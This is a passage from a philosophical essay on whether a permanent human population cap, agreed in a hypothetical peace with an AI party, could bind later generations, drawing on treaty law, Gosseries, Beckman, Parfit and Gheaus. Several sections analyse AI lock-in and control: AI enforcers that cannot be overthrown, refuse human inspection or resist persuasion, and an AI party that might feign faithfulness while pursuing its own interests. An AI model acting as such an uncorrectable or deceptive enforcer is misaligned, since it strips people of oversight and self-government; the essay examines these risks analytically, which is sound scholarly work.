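Colonial subjects were alive when the treaties were made and were shut out, whereas nobody could have asked a person born in 2470 about a population limit agreed before her birth. If absence alone released people, every treaty would lapse as its signers died. The former colonies have never accepted that about their own treaties, because they wanted to make lasting promises, as other states do.

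Colonial powers could also sign treaties that benefited themselves and burdened the people they governed. Parents are better trustees than an empire because they usually care what happens to their children. But this is less reassuring for distant descendants. A cap that first constrained people centuries later would burden strangers, much as colonial treaties could.

Whether people have power over the treaty now probably matters more. Independence gave former colonies their own governments, and the clean slate let those governments decide which obligations to take on. A later generation in a free country already has such a government. If that government can reopen the agreement, its citizens are in the same position as people in any old state who have inherited a treaty they dislike, and they do not need a clean slate. If the AI party has a veto and machines enforce the limit, the citizens'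 position is much more like a colony's, because they live under terms that others chose, that an outsider upholds, and that they cannot vote to change.

Later generations can therefore invoke self-determination to claim a say in the agreement, but not to claim that it lapses whenever a new generation comes of age. This fits Kwan's view that the right belongs to a lasting people. It also means that the AI party, rather than the dead signers, would be in the position of the colonial power.

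### When a new AI system takes over

Suppose the AI party retires after 20 years and a more capable system takes over its machines, resources and role in enforcing the cap. Humans would urgently want to know whether the new system had inherited the duty to keep the peace. Treaty law has no rule for this. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Succession of States in Respect of Treaties with commentaries* (1974) apply only to treaties between states, not to those with other parties such as international organisations.

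Grotius's reasoning would make the answer depend on whether the same body remains under a new head. For a people, the body is the association of its members. For an AI system, it might be the hardware, the trained model, the model's goals or the organisation that runs it, and a new system could share one of these with the signer without sharing the others. For example, it might run on the same chips but have a different model, different goals and a different operator.

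Even a state's identity depends partly on what others will accept. When the Soviet Union broke up, other states generally treated Russia as the same state, and it kept the Soviet seat at the UN. When Yugoslavia broke up, the government in Belgrade also claimed to represent the same state, but the UN did not accept this, and the country eventually had to apply as a new member. Humans might likewise have to decide whether to recognise a new AI system as the party that made the agreement. They would have to decide under pressure if it already controlled the machines.

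The personal equation has more force on the AI side of the bargain than on the human side. Humans might have made peace with one particular system because they had tested it for years and come to trust it. That would not show that they would accept the same cap in return for a promise from a system they did not know. On Dumberry's reasoning, the new system could not demand that humans keep to the limit unless they agreed, but the same reasoning would prevent humans from demanding that it keep the peace.

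The signers could reduce this danger in the agreement by making the AI party a lasting institution, like a company that stays bound by its contracts when its directors leave, and treating each AI system as one of its officers. Replacing a system would then be more like a change of government than a change of state. They could also require every new system to accept the duties before it received any of the resources. Locke's idea that heirs take land with its conditions attached fits this case fairly well, because the new system would be taking over specific resources, which its makers could withhold until the terms were settled.

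A private handover between two AI systems would not be enough to bind humans to the new one. When a colonial power and a new state agreed that the old treaties would pass to the new state, their agreement did not by itself bind the other parties to those treaties, as Article 8 of the Convention confirms. Humans who had not approved the new system would have equally good grounds for saying that they owed it nothing.

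A matching limit on the AI party's copies or chips would also mean little if the party split into five systems and each claimed the whole allowance. A similar problem arose after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their long-range nuclear weapons in July 1991. Within five months the Soviet Union had broken up, leaving such weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In May 1992 the United States signed a protocol with all four rather than simply assume that the limits had passed to them. Under the protocol, the four took on the Soviet Union's obligations and agreed to arrange among themselves how to stay within a single set of limits.

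## Whether the dead can bind the living, and what an AI party would change

Jefferson and Paine denied that the dead have a right to rule the living, while Madison and Burke thought that in some ways they do. All four seem to have assumed that the dead are able to rule the living, which some political philosophers now doubt. If these philosophers are right, the signers could never rule the woman born in 2470, because they would have no means of making her do anything. But this doubt depends on the signers being mortal, and an AI party to the agreement might still exist when she wanted a child.

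### Rules with nobody left to enforce them

The political theorist Ludvig Beckman wrote in 2013 that "only the future can enforce the law on the future". On this view, a law applies only while the government of the day upholds it, and later people who leave an old law alone presumably want to keep it.

In *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?*, Gosseries (2021) tests this claim by comparing periods of time with territories. States often make rules for conduct outside their borders. French criminal law, for example, covers some acts that French nationals commit abroad. Gosseries distinguishes prescriptive jurisdiction, a claim to make rules for another place or time, from enforcement jurisdiction, a claim to go there and enforce them. France doesn't need enforcement jurisdiction abroad, because it can wait until the offender comes home or seize a house he owns in France.

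Neither method works across time. The signers cannot arrest or try someone who exceeds the cap in 2490, because they and she live in different periods. Durable goods can last into later periods, but the signers could withhold them only before anyone had broken the rule, so withholding them would not punish a violation.

Gosseries imagines an Armenian law, in force in 2021, that requires special commemorations of the genocide in 2115 and 2215. Armenians repeal it in 2114. One can still say that the legislators of 2021 claim authority over 2115, but none of them is alive to enforce it. Gosseries concludes that leaving rules to later people is not the same as ruling them, because later people can change or ignore the rules.

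Inherited laws may even get all their authority from the living, who implicitly enact them again. France does not rule Quebec just because both impose French. Similarly, the signers and the people of 2490 could both uphold a limit of 11 billion without the signers ruling anyone in 2490.

If human officials enforced the cap, sceptics would therefore tell the woman born in 2470 to complain to her own government, because its judges and ministers could stop applying the limit at any time. Blaming the dead would understate those officials' responsibility.

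Gosseries allows that a generation can make a rule hard to break by depriving later people of the means. The signers might alter human biology so that no woman could bear more than two children, and nobody in 2490 would have to enforce the limit. Gosseries thinks this stretches the meaning of "enforcement", but also doubts that being ruled has the special importance some theories of democracy give it. Destroying an island keeps people off it more surely than a law against landing there. It would be odd if people deserved a say over a rule about the colour of ice cream but not over a decision that might end humanity. So even if the signers could not rule later people, they could still treat them unjustly.

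The sceptics have not always agreed with each other, or with their own earlier views. Beckman (2016), in *Power and future people's freedom*, argues that constitutional provisions can, under certain conditions, dominate later people by leaving them vulnerable to an earlier generation's capacity to interfere. Beckman argues that greenhouse gas emissions do not dominate later people, however much they harm them. Gosseries holds in a later book that today's decisions do govern future people. Beckman (2025), in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, replies that imposing burdens on people is not the same as governing them, which takes de facto authority, roughly the ability to get people to treat one's directives as reasons and generally comply with them. Beckman thinks one generation is unlikely ever to have this authority over another.

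### Ruling through later officials

Magaña and González-Ricoy (2025) think the dead can have such authority, with help. They first distinguish influence from subjection. Christopher Latham Sholes introduced the QWERTY keyboard in the 1870s, and it may now be too costly to replace even if better layouts exist. Sholes has influenced everyone who types, but nobody is subject to his will, because he never gave anyone an order.

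Kim, by contrast, works in a small family business whose owners forbid her to use the bathroom outside scheduled breaks. She treats their command as a reason to act, either because she accepts it or because the consequences of disobeying would be too severe. Patty works under the same rule at a large corporation, where her line manager enforces it on instructions from senior managers. Patty may never meet the senior managers, but she is subject to them through the line manager.

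On what Magaña and González-Ricoy call the Mediated Subjection View, dead lawmakers can be in the position of those senior managers. They rule later people if three conditions hold:

- The lawmakers tried to guide later people's behaviour through legal rules.
- Later officials treat those rules as reasons and as guides to action.
- Those officials have the power to make others comply, by force if necessary.

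Their main example is the United States Constitution. Judges interpreting it often appeal to the founders' intentions, and even when they don't, they generally keep to the founders' terms.

A permanent cap would meet the first condition by design, but whether it met the others would depend on the officials of 2490. If a registrar refused a couple permission to have a child because the agreement required it, and the police backed the registrar, the signers would be ruling the couple through those officials. If the government had forgotten the agreement and chosen a limit of 11 billion for its own reasons, the couple would get the same refusal without being subject to the signers.

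Magaña and González-Ricoy treat subjection as a matter of degree. It weakens as later people amend the law or judges adapt its broad principles to new circumstances, and it ends when a revolution breaks legal continuity. It is strongest when judges follow the lawmakers' original intentions and the rules are rigid and precise, and few rules could be more so than an unamendable population limit.

Sceptics can reply that later people are always free to stop complying. Magaña and González-Ricoy answer that all the line managers in a firm could stop complying too, but senior management has authority as long as they don't. Stopping is also difficult, because much else comes to depend on an old law, its opponents have to agree on a replacement, and any official who defies it alone has to deal with the officials who still comply.

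This appeal to cost is awkward because cost also keeps the QWERTY keyboard in use, and they deny that cost alone subjects anyone to its inventor, Sholes. They can reply that the Constitution, unlike a keyboard, contains commands. That difference is real, but it means that the dead supply only the command, while the living supply the pressure to obey it.

Another sceptical argument is that the dead can't punish anyone. Magaña and González-Ricoy accept that only the living can make an arrest, but point out that enforcement also requires somebody to write the rules and define the officers' powers, which people can do before they die. An executor who carries out a dead person's wishes is still that person's agent, though a less reliable one because the dead person can no longer dismiss her.

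Sceptics also appeal to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's idea of a "rule of recognition", the standard by which officials decide what counts as valid law. Since each generation of officials upholds its own standard, an old law seems to be valid only because the living accept it. But the standard that living officials uphold may require them to follow a constitution from centuries ago.

The remaining argument is that unborn people have no legal obligations. It would be absurd to say that a sleeping baby is obeying the tax laws, and more absurd to say it of someone not yet conceived. This is compatible with the Mediated Subjection View, under which the signers' law applies to the woman born in 2470 only once she is alive, through officials who are alive too.

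Much of this dispute is about words. Both sides agree that the signers' rule would end if all later officials dropped it. They differ over whether someone who objects to the rule has a complaint against the dead as well as the living. Magaña and González-Ricoy's view seems closer to how law works, since a judge who applies an old treaty does not usually think she is making a new one. But the sceptics are right that the living can end the rule as long as humans enforce it.

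### An enforcer that does not die

The sceptics' argument requires the rule-makers to be gone when somebody breaks the rule. Magaña and González-Ricoy note that Gosseries considered a way around this, in which a generation leaves behind "intelligent time bombs" that can react to later events, but dismissed it as too far-fetched. They reply that officials who follow old instructions already do much the same thing. Advanced AI would fit Gosseries's description more literally than those officials do.

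In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is developed, it could preserve and pursue a wide variety of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The paper is from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

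An institution that lasted so long would first have to preserve its instructions. Writing does this only partly, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never imagined. With AGI, an institution could store whole minds that understood its purpose and consult them about new cases. Besides setting the figure of 11 billion, the signers could spend years explaining to an AI system whom they meant to count, so that it could later judge whether a person running in three copies was one human or three.

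A system can also correct errors by comparing digital copies. Suppose each copy of a binary digit has a 1% chance of flipping between checks, and the errors are independent. With three copies, the majority will be wrong about 1 time in 3,400. With five, it will be wrong about 1 time in 100,000. Storing the copies far apart makes it less likely that an earthquake or other local disaster will destroy them all.

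The institution would also have to keep acting as its founders intended. Human officials also want other things, such as status or an easy life. AI systems might be more single-minded, and their makers could test them in many simulated situations. But nobody has yet solved what researchers call the alignment problem, which is how to reliably give an AI system exactly the goals its makers intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a relatively simple solution would be enough, because the systems would not have to be much more capable than humans, and a dominant institution could prevent the use of rival systems.

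An AI system's goals might still drift as it learned about the world. To prevent this, the institution could restart an unchanged copy of the original system, describe the new situation to it and ask what to do. It could brief several copies in different ways and compare their answers, or regularly return its working systems to a tested state. A very cautious institution might shield its systems from any argument that seemed to unsettle them, or even halt philosophical and technological progress. Some of these methods would raise serious ethical problems if the systems had moral status. They would also keep the enforcer from being moved by good arguments. If the woman born in 2470 had an excellent case for raising the cap, an institution built to resist all change might treat being persuaded by it as a malfunction.

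Finally, it must be impossible to overthrow the institution, and a ruler's long life is not enough to ensure that. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. They therefore assume an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, which most of the world's major powers might agree to set up. Loyal AI systems would do all its essential work, so a strike or mutiny by humans could not stop it. It could watch everyone else closely enough to prevent them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution, or from leaving for unclaimed parts of space. That last restriction would take away the freedom to leave that Locke's theory of tacit consent seems to require.

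They are less sure that an institution could keep its systems' goals fixed than that it could preserve information and fend off threats. They are especially confident that an institution could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by allowing no progress at all. But over billions or trillions of years, it might meet an alien civilisation as strong as itself. They argue that such stability is feasible but say little about how likely anyone is to bring it about.

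Four centuries is one part in 2,500 of a million years, so the million-year claim could be far too optimistic and an enforcer could still last until 2490. The assumption of dominance is a bigger problem, because it would not hold if the two sides made peace because neither could safely fight the other. If the AI party alone were dominant, it could enforce the cap, but humans could not independently enforce the peace. The safeguards against drift also depend on somebody being able to inspect and restart the enforcer, and an AI party negotiating on its own behalf might not let humans do either.

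### AI built to keep the agreement

The two sides could instead build a separate system to enforce their agreement. Bostrom and Shulman call such systems "treaty bots" and think they could enforce permanent treaties, constitutions and laws. A treaty bot could also make new kinds of agreement possible by applying terms that call for judgment and are too vague for an ordinary contract. For many purposes, it would have to be at least as capable as a human.

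Each side would need to know that the other had not hidden anything in the system. They could build it together and make it transparent to both, but this would fail if one side could not detect a subtle flaw the other had planted. Or the less sophisticated side could design the system and the more sophisticated side could inspect it, but this would fail if the less sophisticated side could not design one capable enough.

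Humans would probably be the less sophisticated side. They might be able to design a system that counts people and restricts births, but one that restrains the AI party would be much harder to build. Humans could then be held to the population cap with no way to enforce the guarantee of peace.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how a dominant power could make a constitution last indefinitely. The power would train an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. It would then put the AGI in charge of the government, or design every military and police system to obey the constitution and accept the AGI's ruling in disputes. It would store copies of the AGI in several places, and the government would periodically reload the original to check that the working systems had kept to their goals. MacAskill compares this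 to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court what the US Constitution means. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the paper, adds that the ghosts' views would be decisive.

Two countries could make a binding treaty in much the same way, provided each could verify that all the other's military and police systems were loyal to the treaty. MacAskill thinks both might want such a treaty to avoid war, though not necessarily a permanent one. The same method might work between humans and an AI party, but the AI party would have to open its own systems to inspection too, since they would be among the forces the treaty had to control.

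A population cap could become permanent even if the technology enforcing it were imperfect at first. MacAskill describes rulers who can secure their position for only 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those to secure 40 more. If the period kept doubling, six periods would cover 630 years. If signers accepted an AI enforcer for a trial decade, they and their descendants might therefore never get another chance to end the cap.

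### Whose will later humans would be subject to

Suppose the AI party enforces the cap in 2490 because it fears a larger rival or wants the energy that more people would use. Gosseries discusses a similar case, a foreign debt left by a generation that has entirely died out. The living might like to repudiate it, but the creditors are also alive and want their money. Gosseries says such a creditor acts as an enforcing agent of the past contract. But the force behind the contract comes from people alive now, and Gosseries does not conclude from the example that the dead rule anyone.

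The AI party would have an even stronger position than that creditor, because it would have made the bargain itself. Humans would be directly subject to the AI party, as Kim is to the owners of the shop. The signers' consent might help to justify what it did, but their wishes would not control it. If it came to think that 20 billion humans would do no harm, it could let the limit rise, even if every signer had wanted 11 billion. The dead-hand objection would then be aimed at the wrong party, because the woman born in 2470 would have a complaint about a powerful neighbour, much like a colony's.

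If the signers had built an AI system to carry out their instructions, with no interest of its own in how many humans there were, all three conditions of the Mediated Subjection View would hold more firmly than they could with human officials. Judges may come to sympathise with the people in front of them, and a government can stop paying its police. A system that ran its own power stations and repaired its own machines would not depend on anyone's cooperation, so later people would lose the veto the sceptics rely on.

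The dead would most clearly rule the living if all the system's aims came from the signers and it could not revise them. Beckman could still say, correctly, that the future was enforcing the law on the future, since the system would be running in 2490, but it is hard to see what will of its own the system would be imposing.

If the system contained emulations of the signers, it would be less clear that the signers were dead. If a person can survive as an emulation, as Bostrom and Shulman think, the people of 2490 would be subject to signers who were still alive, and Jefferson's 19-year limit would give them little help.

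A treaty bot would serve both sides, so whether later humans could change the cap would depend on whom the bot counted as the human side. If it took instructions from living humans and the AI party together, the two could agree to raise the cap, and later humans would share control of it with the AI party. If it recognised only the original signers, the AI party could not raise the cap even if it wanted to, because the human signers would be dead.

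An AI that enforced the cap as the signers' faithful agent might look the same from the outside, for centuries, as one that wanted the cap for its own reasons. The second might claim to be only honouring the signers' wishes. The difference would show when its interests conflicted with those wishes, for example if the records showed that the signers had meant the cap to lapse once humans could live away from the Earth. A faithful agent would then stop enforcing it, whereas a party with an interest in keeping humans few would look for a reason to continue.

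Such power could matter long before anyone used it. Beckman examines an idea of domination on which people can be unfree because others can interfere with them, even if those others hold back. In 2300 the population might be far below the limit, with no couple refused a child. If the enforcer were already in place, people might still have a complaint then, nearly two centuries before the cap first prevented a birth.

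### Power and the right to use it

Even an enforcer that never failed would need a right to enforce. Magaña and González-Ricoy set aside whether an enforcer has that right. On their account, the dead may rule through officials who apply an abhorrent old law, even if those officials have a moral duty to disobey it.

General acceptance of the cap would not settle the matter either. MacAskill suggests that advanced technology may let people choose the preferences of their biological children as well as those of the AI systems they create. The signers' descendants could then grow up content with however many children the cap allowed. Enforcement would be easy, and hardly anyone would complain. But if earlier people had designed that contentment to protect the cap, it could not show that they had been entitled to impose it.

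Sceptics argue that the dead have no legitimate authority over the living. Gosseries (2025), in *Sovereignty across living generations*, argues that decision-making power should go, as far as possible, to people in proportion to how much a decision affects them. If nothing that happens now can significantly affect the dead, they should have no say. The living may have good reason to keep inherited rules for changing a constitution, since instability is harmful, but they have no duty to obey the dead. On this view, an AI that faithfully enforced the signers' wishes after their deaths would be acting for people who no longer had any claim to decide.

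Beckman (2023), in *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power*, holds that people in a legitimate democracy can both help make policy and determine the rules of their political framework. If citizens can vote to change an old population cap, human officials who uphold it leave them that power. An AI that kept enforcing the cap after they voted to change it would take that power away, even if it interpreted the agreement accurately.

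The AI party is harder to exclude than the dead signers, because it would still exist and human numbers might affect it. If it has interests that matter morally, Gosseries's principle would give it some say over the cap, in proportion to what it stood to lose. It would have little say if humans held a fixed collective share and posed no threat, because parents would then have far more at stake in a birth.

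## Whether limiting births differs from other inherited obligations

A population cap differs from an inherited debt or border because it helps determine who will exist to inherit it. The difference is partly one of degree, since almost any large policy changes who is born. The European Commission found that its Erasmus student exchange scheme may have led to more than a million babies, a figure the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites in its entry on justice between generations. But those births were a side effect of Erasmus, whereas the signers would adopt a cap in order to limit the number of people, and it would work by restricting whether others may have children.

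Many people think only parents should decide how many children to have. *The Value in Procreation* quotes U Thant, then secretary-general of the United Nations, who said in 1967 that choices about family size "must irrevocably rest with the family itself". If he was right, parliaments have never had the power to make those choices and so cannot sign it away.

### Owing one's existence to the agreement

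Suppose the AI party offers the signers a choice between a cap of 11 billion and a cap of 9 billion with a larger share of resources for the next fifty years. They take the lower cap, and in 2490 a woman of 20 learns that there is no free place for the child she wants. If the signers had chosen the higher cap, people would have taken different jobs, moved to different cities, and had children with different partners or at different times. A child conceived even a moment later would probably come from a different sperm cell, and so would be someone else. After four centuries of such changes, this woman would almost certainly never have been born. If her life is worth living, the lower cap did not make her worse off, even though it seems obvious that the signers treated her badly.

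Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and the British philosopher Derek Parfit gave it its best-known form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes one of his cases, in which a community decides to deplete its natural resources rather than conserve them. People live slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that. Everyone alive in the bad times owes their existence to the decision, so it is hard to name anybody it harmed. Parfit thought that such a large fall in quality of life must still count against depletion. If he was right, something can be bad without being bad for anyone in particular.

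The American philosopher Gregory Kavka had come close to the same problem in 1978. In "The Futurity Problem", which God and the Good Life presents in extracts, he wrote that future people pose a problem more because they might never exist than because they do not exist yet. How many there will be, and what they will be like, depends on people now alive. In *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982), he added that the slightest difference in the conditions of conception can produce a different person. He noted that Parfit, Robert Adams and Thomas Schwartz had each used this fact in a startling argument that we have no obligation to promote the well-being of any generation beyond, at most, the next few.

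The signers therefore left the woman born in 2470 neither worse off nor better off than she would otherwise have been, because without the agreement she would not have existed. Other people would be living in ruins, or nobody would, so a defender of the cap cannot tell her that the peace spared her that life. Madison thought that later people owe something for the improvements they inherit, but his weighing of burdens and benefits has no baseline if it must compare her life with the one she would have had without the agreement. One could say that existence itself was the benefit, but then she would owe a similar debt for every war and railway that helped bring her ancestors together.

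Her complaint about enforcement is different. If she applies for permission to have a child and an official or a machine refuses, the refusal makes her worse off, because she already exists and would still exist if the permit were granted. The non-identity problem may provide a defense for the people who made the rule, but not for those who apply it in her lifetime, including an AI party that was also there at the signing. It also gives the signers little defense against complaints from their own children, many of whom would already be alive when the agreement took effect.

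She may also have a complaint against the signers, if an act can harm a person without leaving her worse off than she was before or might have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a threshold conception of harm, on which an act can harm someone by bringing her into existence below a level that morality requires, even if she could not have existed above it. Whether the signers harmed her on this view depends on where the threshold lies. If a decent life includes the chance to raise a child, a cap that denied her any child would put her below the threshold, but one that denied her only a third child probably would not.

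Some philosophers reply that a person born under the cap would waive this complaint, because she would rather live under it than not live at all. That doesn't seem to follow. A man born into slavery may owe his existence to the trade that brought his parents together and be glad to be alive, but few would say this cancels his complaint about being a slave.

Parfit thought it should make no moral difference that our choices affect which people will exist. He imagined two medical programmes that prevent the same handicap in children. One tests pregnant women and treats the fetus. The other tests women before they conceive and advises those with the condition to wait at least two months while it is treated. The first programme helps children who are already on the way, while the second changes which children are born. If there is money for only one, and both would spare equally many families,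 it is hard to believe that the first has a stronger claim. If Parfit is right, a population cap that would be unfair to a fixed group of later people is just as unfair when the cap affects who those people are.

### People the cap would keep from being born

When the population is at the cap, some couples who want children will not have them, and the children they would have had will never exist. This raises the question of whether those children also have a claim against the signers.

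If morality concerns only effects on particular people, a limit on births does not harm those who are never born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it implausible that anyone has a right to exist, and notes that a couple who choose not to have children do not harm the children they might have had. The philosopher Jan Narveson expressed the underlying idea by saying that we are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people. On this view, the 55 million births a year that a cap of 11 billion might at first prevent, in the earlier example of a growing population, are no loss to the people who are never born.

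The answer changes on the total view, which Rawls rejected. This is the utilitarian view that we should aim for the largest sum of well-being. On this view, the absence of a life that would have gone well is a loss, although nobody suffers it. Even if humanity's collective share of resources is fixed, doubling the population is an improvement if each person has more than half the well-being people had before, which might be possible if the share is very large. The same reasoning eventually favours an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and most moral philosophers still find it hard to accept.

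The total view is also a risky basis for defending unborn humans against the AI party, because the well-being it counts need not be human. A few extra copies of one of Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries might more than make up for a prevented human birth. The total view would then support a low limit on humans and no limit on the machines.

Including spokesmen for the unborn among the negotiators raises a related difficulty. In a paper in Roussos and Bowman's *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2021), Gustaf Arrhenius considers the principle that everyone a decision affects should have influence in proportion to their stake in it. He gives possible future people guardians to represent them, and finds that some versions of the principle lead to total utilitarianism. If each guardian's vote is weighted by his charge's well-being, for example, adding up the votes amounts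 to adding up the well-being. The signers would have to decide whether to represent only people who will live under the cap or also those whose births it would prevent. They could represent only the first group without accepting total utilitarianism, though they would not know exactly who those people were.

Kavka takes a position between neutrality and the total view. He imagines everyone now alive agreeing to be sterilised so that they can consume and pollute as they please. No later generation would exist to suffer unfair treatment, but Kavka still thinks a moral person has reason to want humanity to survive. Future lives would have the same value as ours, and without them humanity's work in art and science would stop. These are strong reasons against extinction but much weaker ones against a cap of 11 billion, under which people would go on living good lives and making discoveries.

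People who would never be born under a population limit may give the signers a reason to set it higher. It is doubtful that they can have a grievance against the limit, but living people who want children can have one.

### A right that repeats itself

Gheaus (2016), in *The Right to Parent and Duties Concerning Future Generations*, applies to parenthood the idea that adults must leave today's children able to treat their own children fairly. The argument has three premises:

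1. Every child has a right to adequate life prospects.
2. For a child who could become an adequate parent, adequate prospects include enough resources to raise children justly.
3. Having enough to raise children justly includes having enough to let those children raise their own children justly.

The first premise is modest because it requires only that children have enough, which is less demanding than equality, and it concerns duties adults owe to children already alive.

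The second rests on work by Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, who argue that people have a fundamental interest in being parents. A parent is responsible for somebody who cannot leave, and who at first offers love and trust without conditions. Brighouse and Swift think no other close relationship can replace this for most people who want it. The interest is in raising a child, so adoption can satisfy it, but a whole generation cannot become parents through adoption alone, because somebody has to give birth to the children.

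Together these premises give each child a right to enough resources to become a parent. The third premise extends the right. Suppose today's adults leave only enough for two more generations. Their children could have children, but those grandchildren would have to choose between remaining childless and having children they could not provide for. Adequate parents would not put their child in that position. Today's children therefore can't become parents justly either, and today's adults have already wronged them. The same reasoning applies if the resources would last for three generations, or thirty, so each generation must leave a world that can support parents indefinitely.

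This avoids the non-identity problem, because today's adults owe the whole duty to today's children. The duty is connected to the woman born in 2470 only through a long chain of parents, each of whom needed their own children to be able to do right by a child in turn.

Gheaus thinks only a limited number of people can live adequately at once, and that when the population reaches that number, the rules should not allow births above replacement, the rate at which each generation just replaces itself. A cap that still lets couples have about two children would leave the right to parent intact. A cap might infringe that right if it were set below the present population, or if people suddenly began living longer and this made it much tighter. Gheaus suggests that in a world already too crowded for births at replacement, several adults might have a duty to raise a child together. She leaves open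 how many could do so before it stopped being parenthood in the relevant sense.

Her argument also implies that the signers cannot waive later people's right to parent. Today's adults could have larger families than the world could otherwise sustain if the next generation validly waived that right, but children cannot make such a decision with authority. If the signers' own children can't waive the right, people not yet conceived certainly can't. Kwan objected to permanently waiving a power that a people holds together, but the right to parent belongs to individuals, so even a unanimous vote would waive it only for those who voted.

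Defenders of the agreement could argue that parents often make choices that restrict their children for life. Parents who emigrate may be right to go, even if their children lose a language and contact with their cousins. Signers who gave up some reproductive freedom for peace could say they did the same kind of thing. The comparison is fair if the cap only prevents people from having a third or fourth child, but much less convincing if it leaves some people with none. Parents who emigrate also have to live with the children whose lives they have changed, while signers would never meet many of the people they bind.

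Gheaus offers a different comparison. Mary takes Ann on a surprise holiday to a place that has only enough drinking water for its residents. The residents are meek, so Ann could easily take their water. Even if she does not, she has a complaint against Mary, who has made her choose between thirst and injustice. The woman born in 2470 might face a similar choice if having a child meant taking a place that another couple needed. But Ann's complaint assumes that Mary could have avoided the problem without sacrificing any fundamental interest of her own. Signers who expected a war might not have had that option.

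The second premise is the most open to dispute, since plenty of people live well without children. For readers who doubt it, Gheaus suggests a substitute from Samuel Scheffler, who argues that many of our projects would seem pointless if we thought no generation would follow ours. This supports her conclusion about leaving a sustainable world, but it offers little support to someone the cap leaves childless, because other people's children would be enough to keep that person's projects from seeming pointless.

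Earl (2021), in *Against Procreative Moral Rights*, denies that there is a distinctive moral right to procreate or not as one chooses. If that is correct, objections to a cap must rest on more general rights, such as the right to control one's own body. Those rights would count heavily against forced sterilisation but much less against a tax on third children.

### How large families can use up later chances

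Concern for later people's freedom to have children may also be a reason to limit births now. *Universal procreation rights and future generations* (Campbell, Kolk and Mosquera, 2022) argues that there is no universal right to have more children than the replacement level, about two per woman.

Their working paper in the volume by Roussos and Bowman starts from the premise that the human population cannot grow beyond some limit, whether that is 10 billion or 500 billion. If women had three children each, at an average age of 30, and few people died young, 8 billion people would become 31 billion within a century. Slower growth only delays reaching the limit. If four women in five had two children and the fifth had three, 8 billion would still become 500 billion in about 1,300 years.

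People in every generation therefore could not all exercise a right to three children. Campbell and his co-authors suspect that such a right cannot exist at all. If two people each had a right to eat more than half of a cake, for example, each would be entitled to do something that the other was entitled to prevent. This reasoning need not rule out a right to marry, even though every wedding removes two people from the pool of possible partners, because that pool is renewed with each generation, while the room for population growth is not.

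Campbell and his co-authors put more weight on equality than Gheaus does. In their view, the chance to have a larger family is like coal or timber, a stock that early users can exhaust. They appeal to Locke's condition that someone who takes a resource from nature must leave "enough and as good" for others. A generation that averages three children and leaves its successors able to average only two has not met that condition. Gheaus's argument would allow this so long as the successors could still be parents, which they see as a gap in her account. They think most people value having a child of their own as well as raising one.

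International declarations usually describe the freedom to have children without any such limit. The UN's 1994 conference on population affirmed the right of couples and individuals to decide "freely and responsibly" how many children to have. If responsibility includes leaving room for people born later, the word "responsibly" could allow for such a limit.

This argument supports a cap less than it first appears to. Campbell and his co-authors are concerned with natural limits, whereas the signers would be creating a limit themselves. If the Earth and its technology could support 50 billion people, a cap of 11 billion would make places scarce some three centuries sooner, assuming growth of half a percent a year. Once a cap existed, the argument that shortages call for restraint would be a good reason for the signers not to fill it themselves, but it could hardly justify adopting a cap that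 creates the shortage.

The appeal to equality has its own difficulties. Heikkinen (2026) notes in *Equality and the Future* that if inequality is bad in itself, the prospect of future people being better off than us seems to be a reason against creating them, because their existence would make human history more unequal. Similarly, if later people will have fewer chances to have children than we do, having no later people would avoid the inequality, but nobody would call that a solution. Locke's condition is less vulnerable to this problem because it concerns what to leave for others and doesn't make equality a goal to be reached by any means.

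### Whether justice supplies the number

An argument for limiting births does not by itself justify a limit of 11 billion. Meijers thinks a wide range of population sizes is compatible with justice, which gives no reason to choose that number. Meijers cites the economist John Roemer, who observed that any population can have a just distribution of resources. If two worlds are each internally just, it makes little sense to call the more crowded one less just.

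Some inherited laws hardly need the authority of the people who passed them. A two-century-old ban on slavery binds people today mainly because slavery is wrong. The exact figure in a population agreement has no comparable moral reason behind it. If later people ask why the limit is 11 billion rather than 13 billion, the answer may be that the two sides settled on that number.

Rules can bind people even when their content is arbitrary. Drivers must keep to one side of the road, though it matters little which. A peace might need a fixed number in the same way, so that each side could tell whether the other was complying. But keeping to one side is almost no burden on drivers, and a country can change sides, as Sweden did in 1967, whereas the number in the agreement would decide whether some people could have children. The need to check compliance is therefore a good reason to set a number,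 but not to make it permanent.

Meijers also doubts that people should have to bear the results of their ancestors' decisions about population, as Rawls thought they should. In Rawls's example, two countries, which the philosopher David Miller named Condominium and Procreatia, begin equally rich. Condominium keeps its population stable, while Procreatia lets its population grow and ends up much poorer. Rawls held that Condominium owes Procreatia no redistribution, because each people made its own choice. Meijers objects that holding people responsible for decisions taken before they existed is hard to reconcile with treating each person as a separate object of moral concern. The best defence of doing so is that governments plan more carefully when their own people will bear the cost. Even so, Meijers thinks that other countries may owe help to descendants who inherit poverty from an earlier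 failure to plan.

That defence depends on people caring about those who will bear the burden, which is a reasonable assumption for their grandchildren but a doubtful one for strangers four centuries away. It is also weaker under a worldwide ceiling, because Procreatia's growth would use up places that couples in Condominium might later want for their children. Condominium could then be restricted by a decision that neither its living citizens nor their ancestors made.

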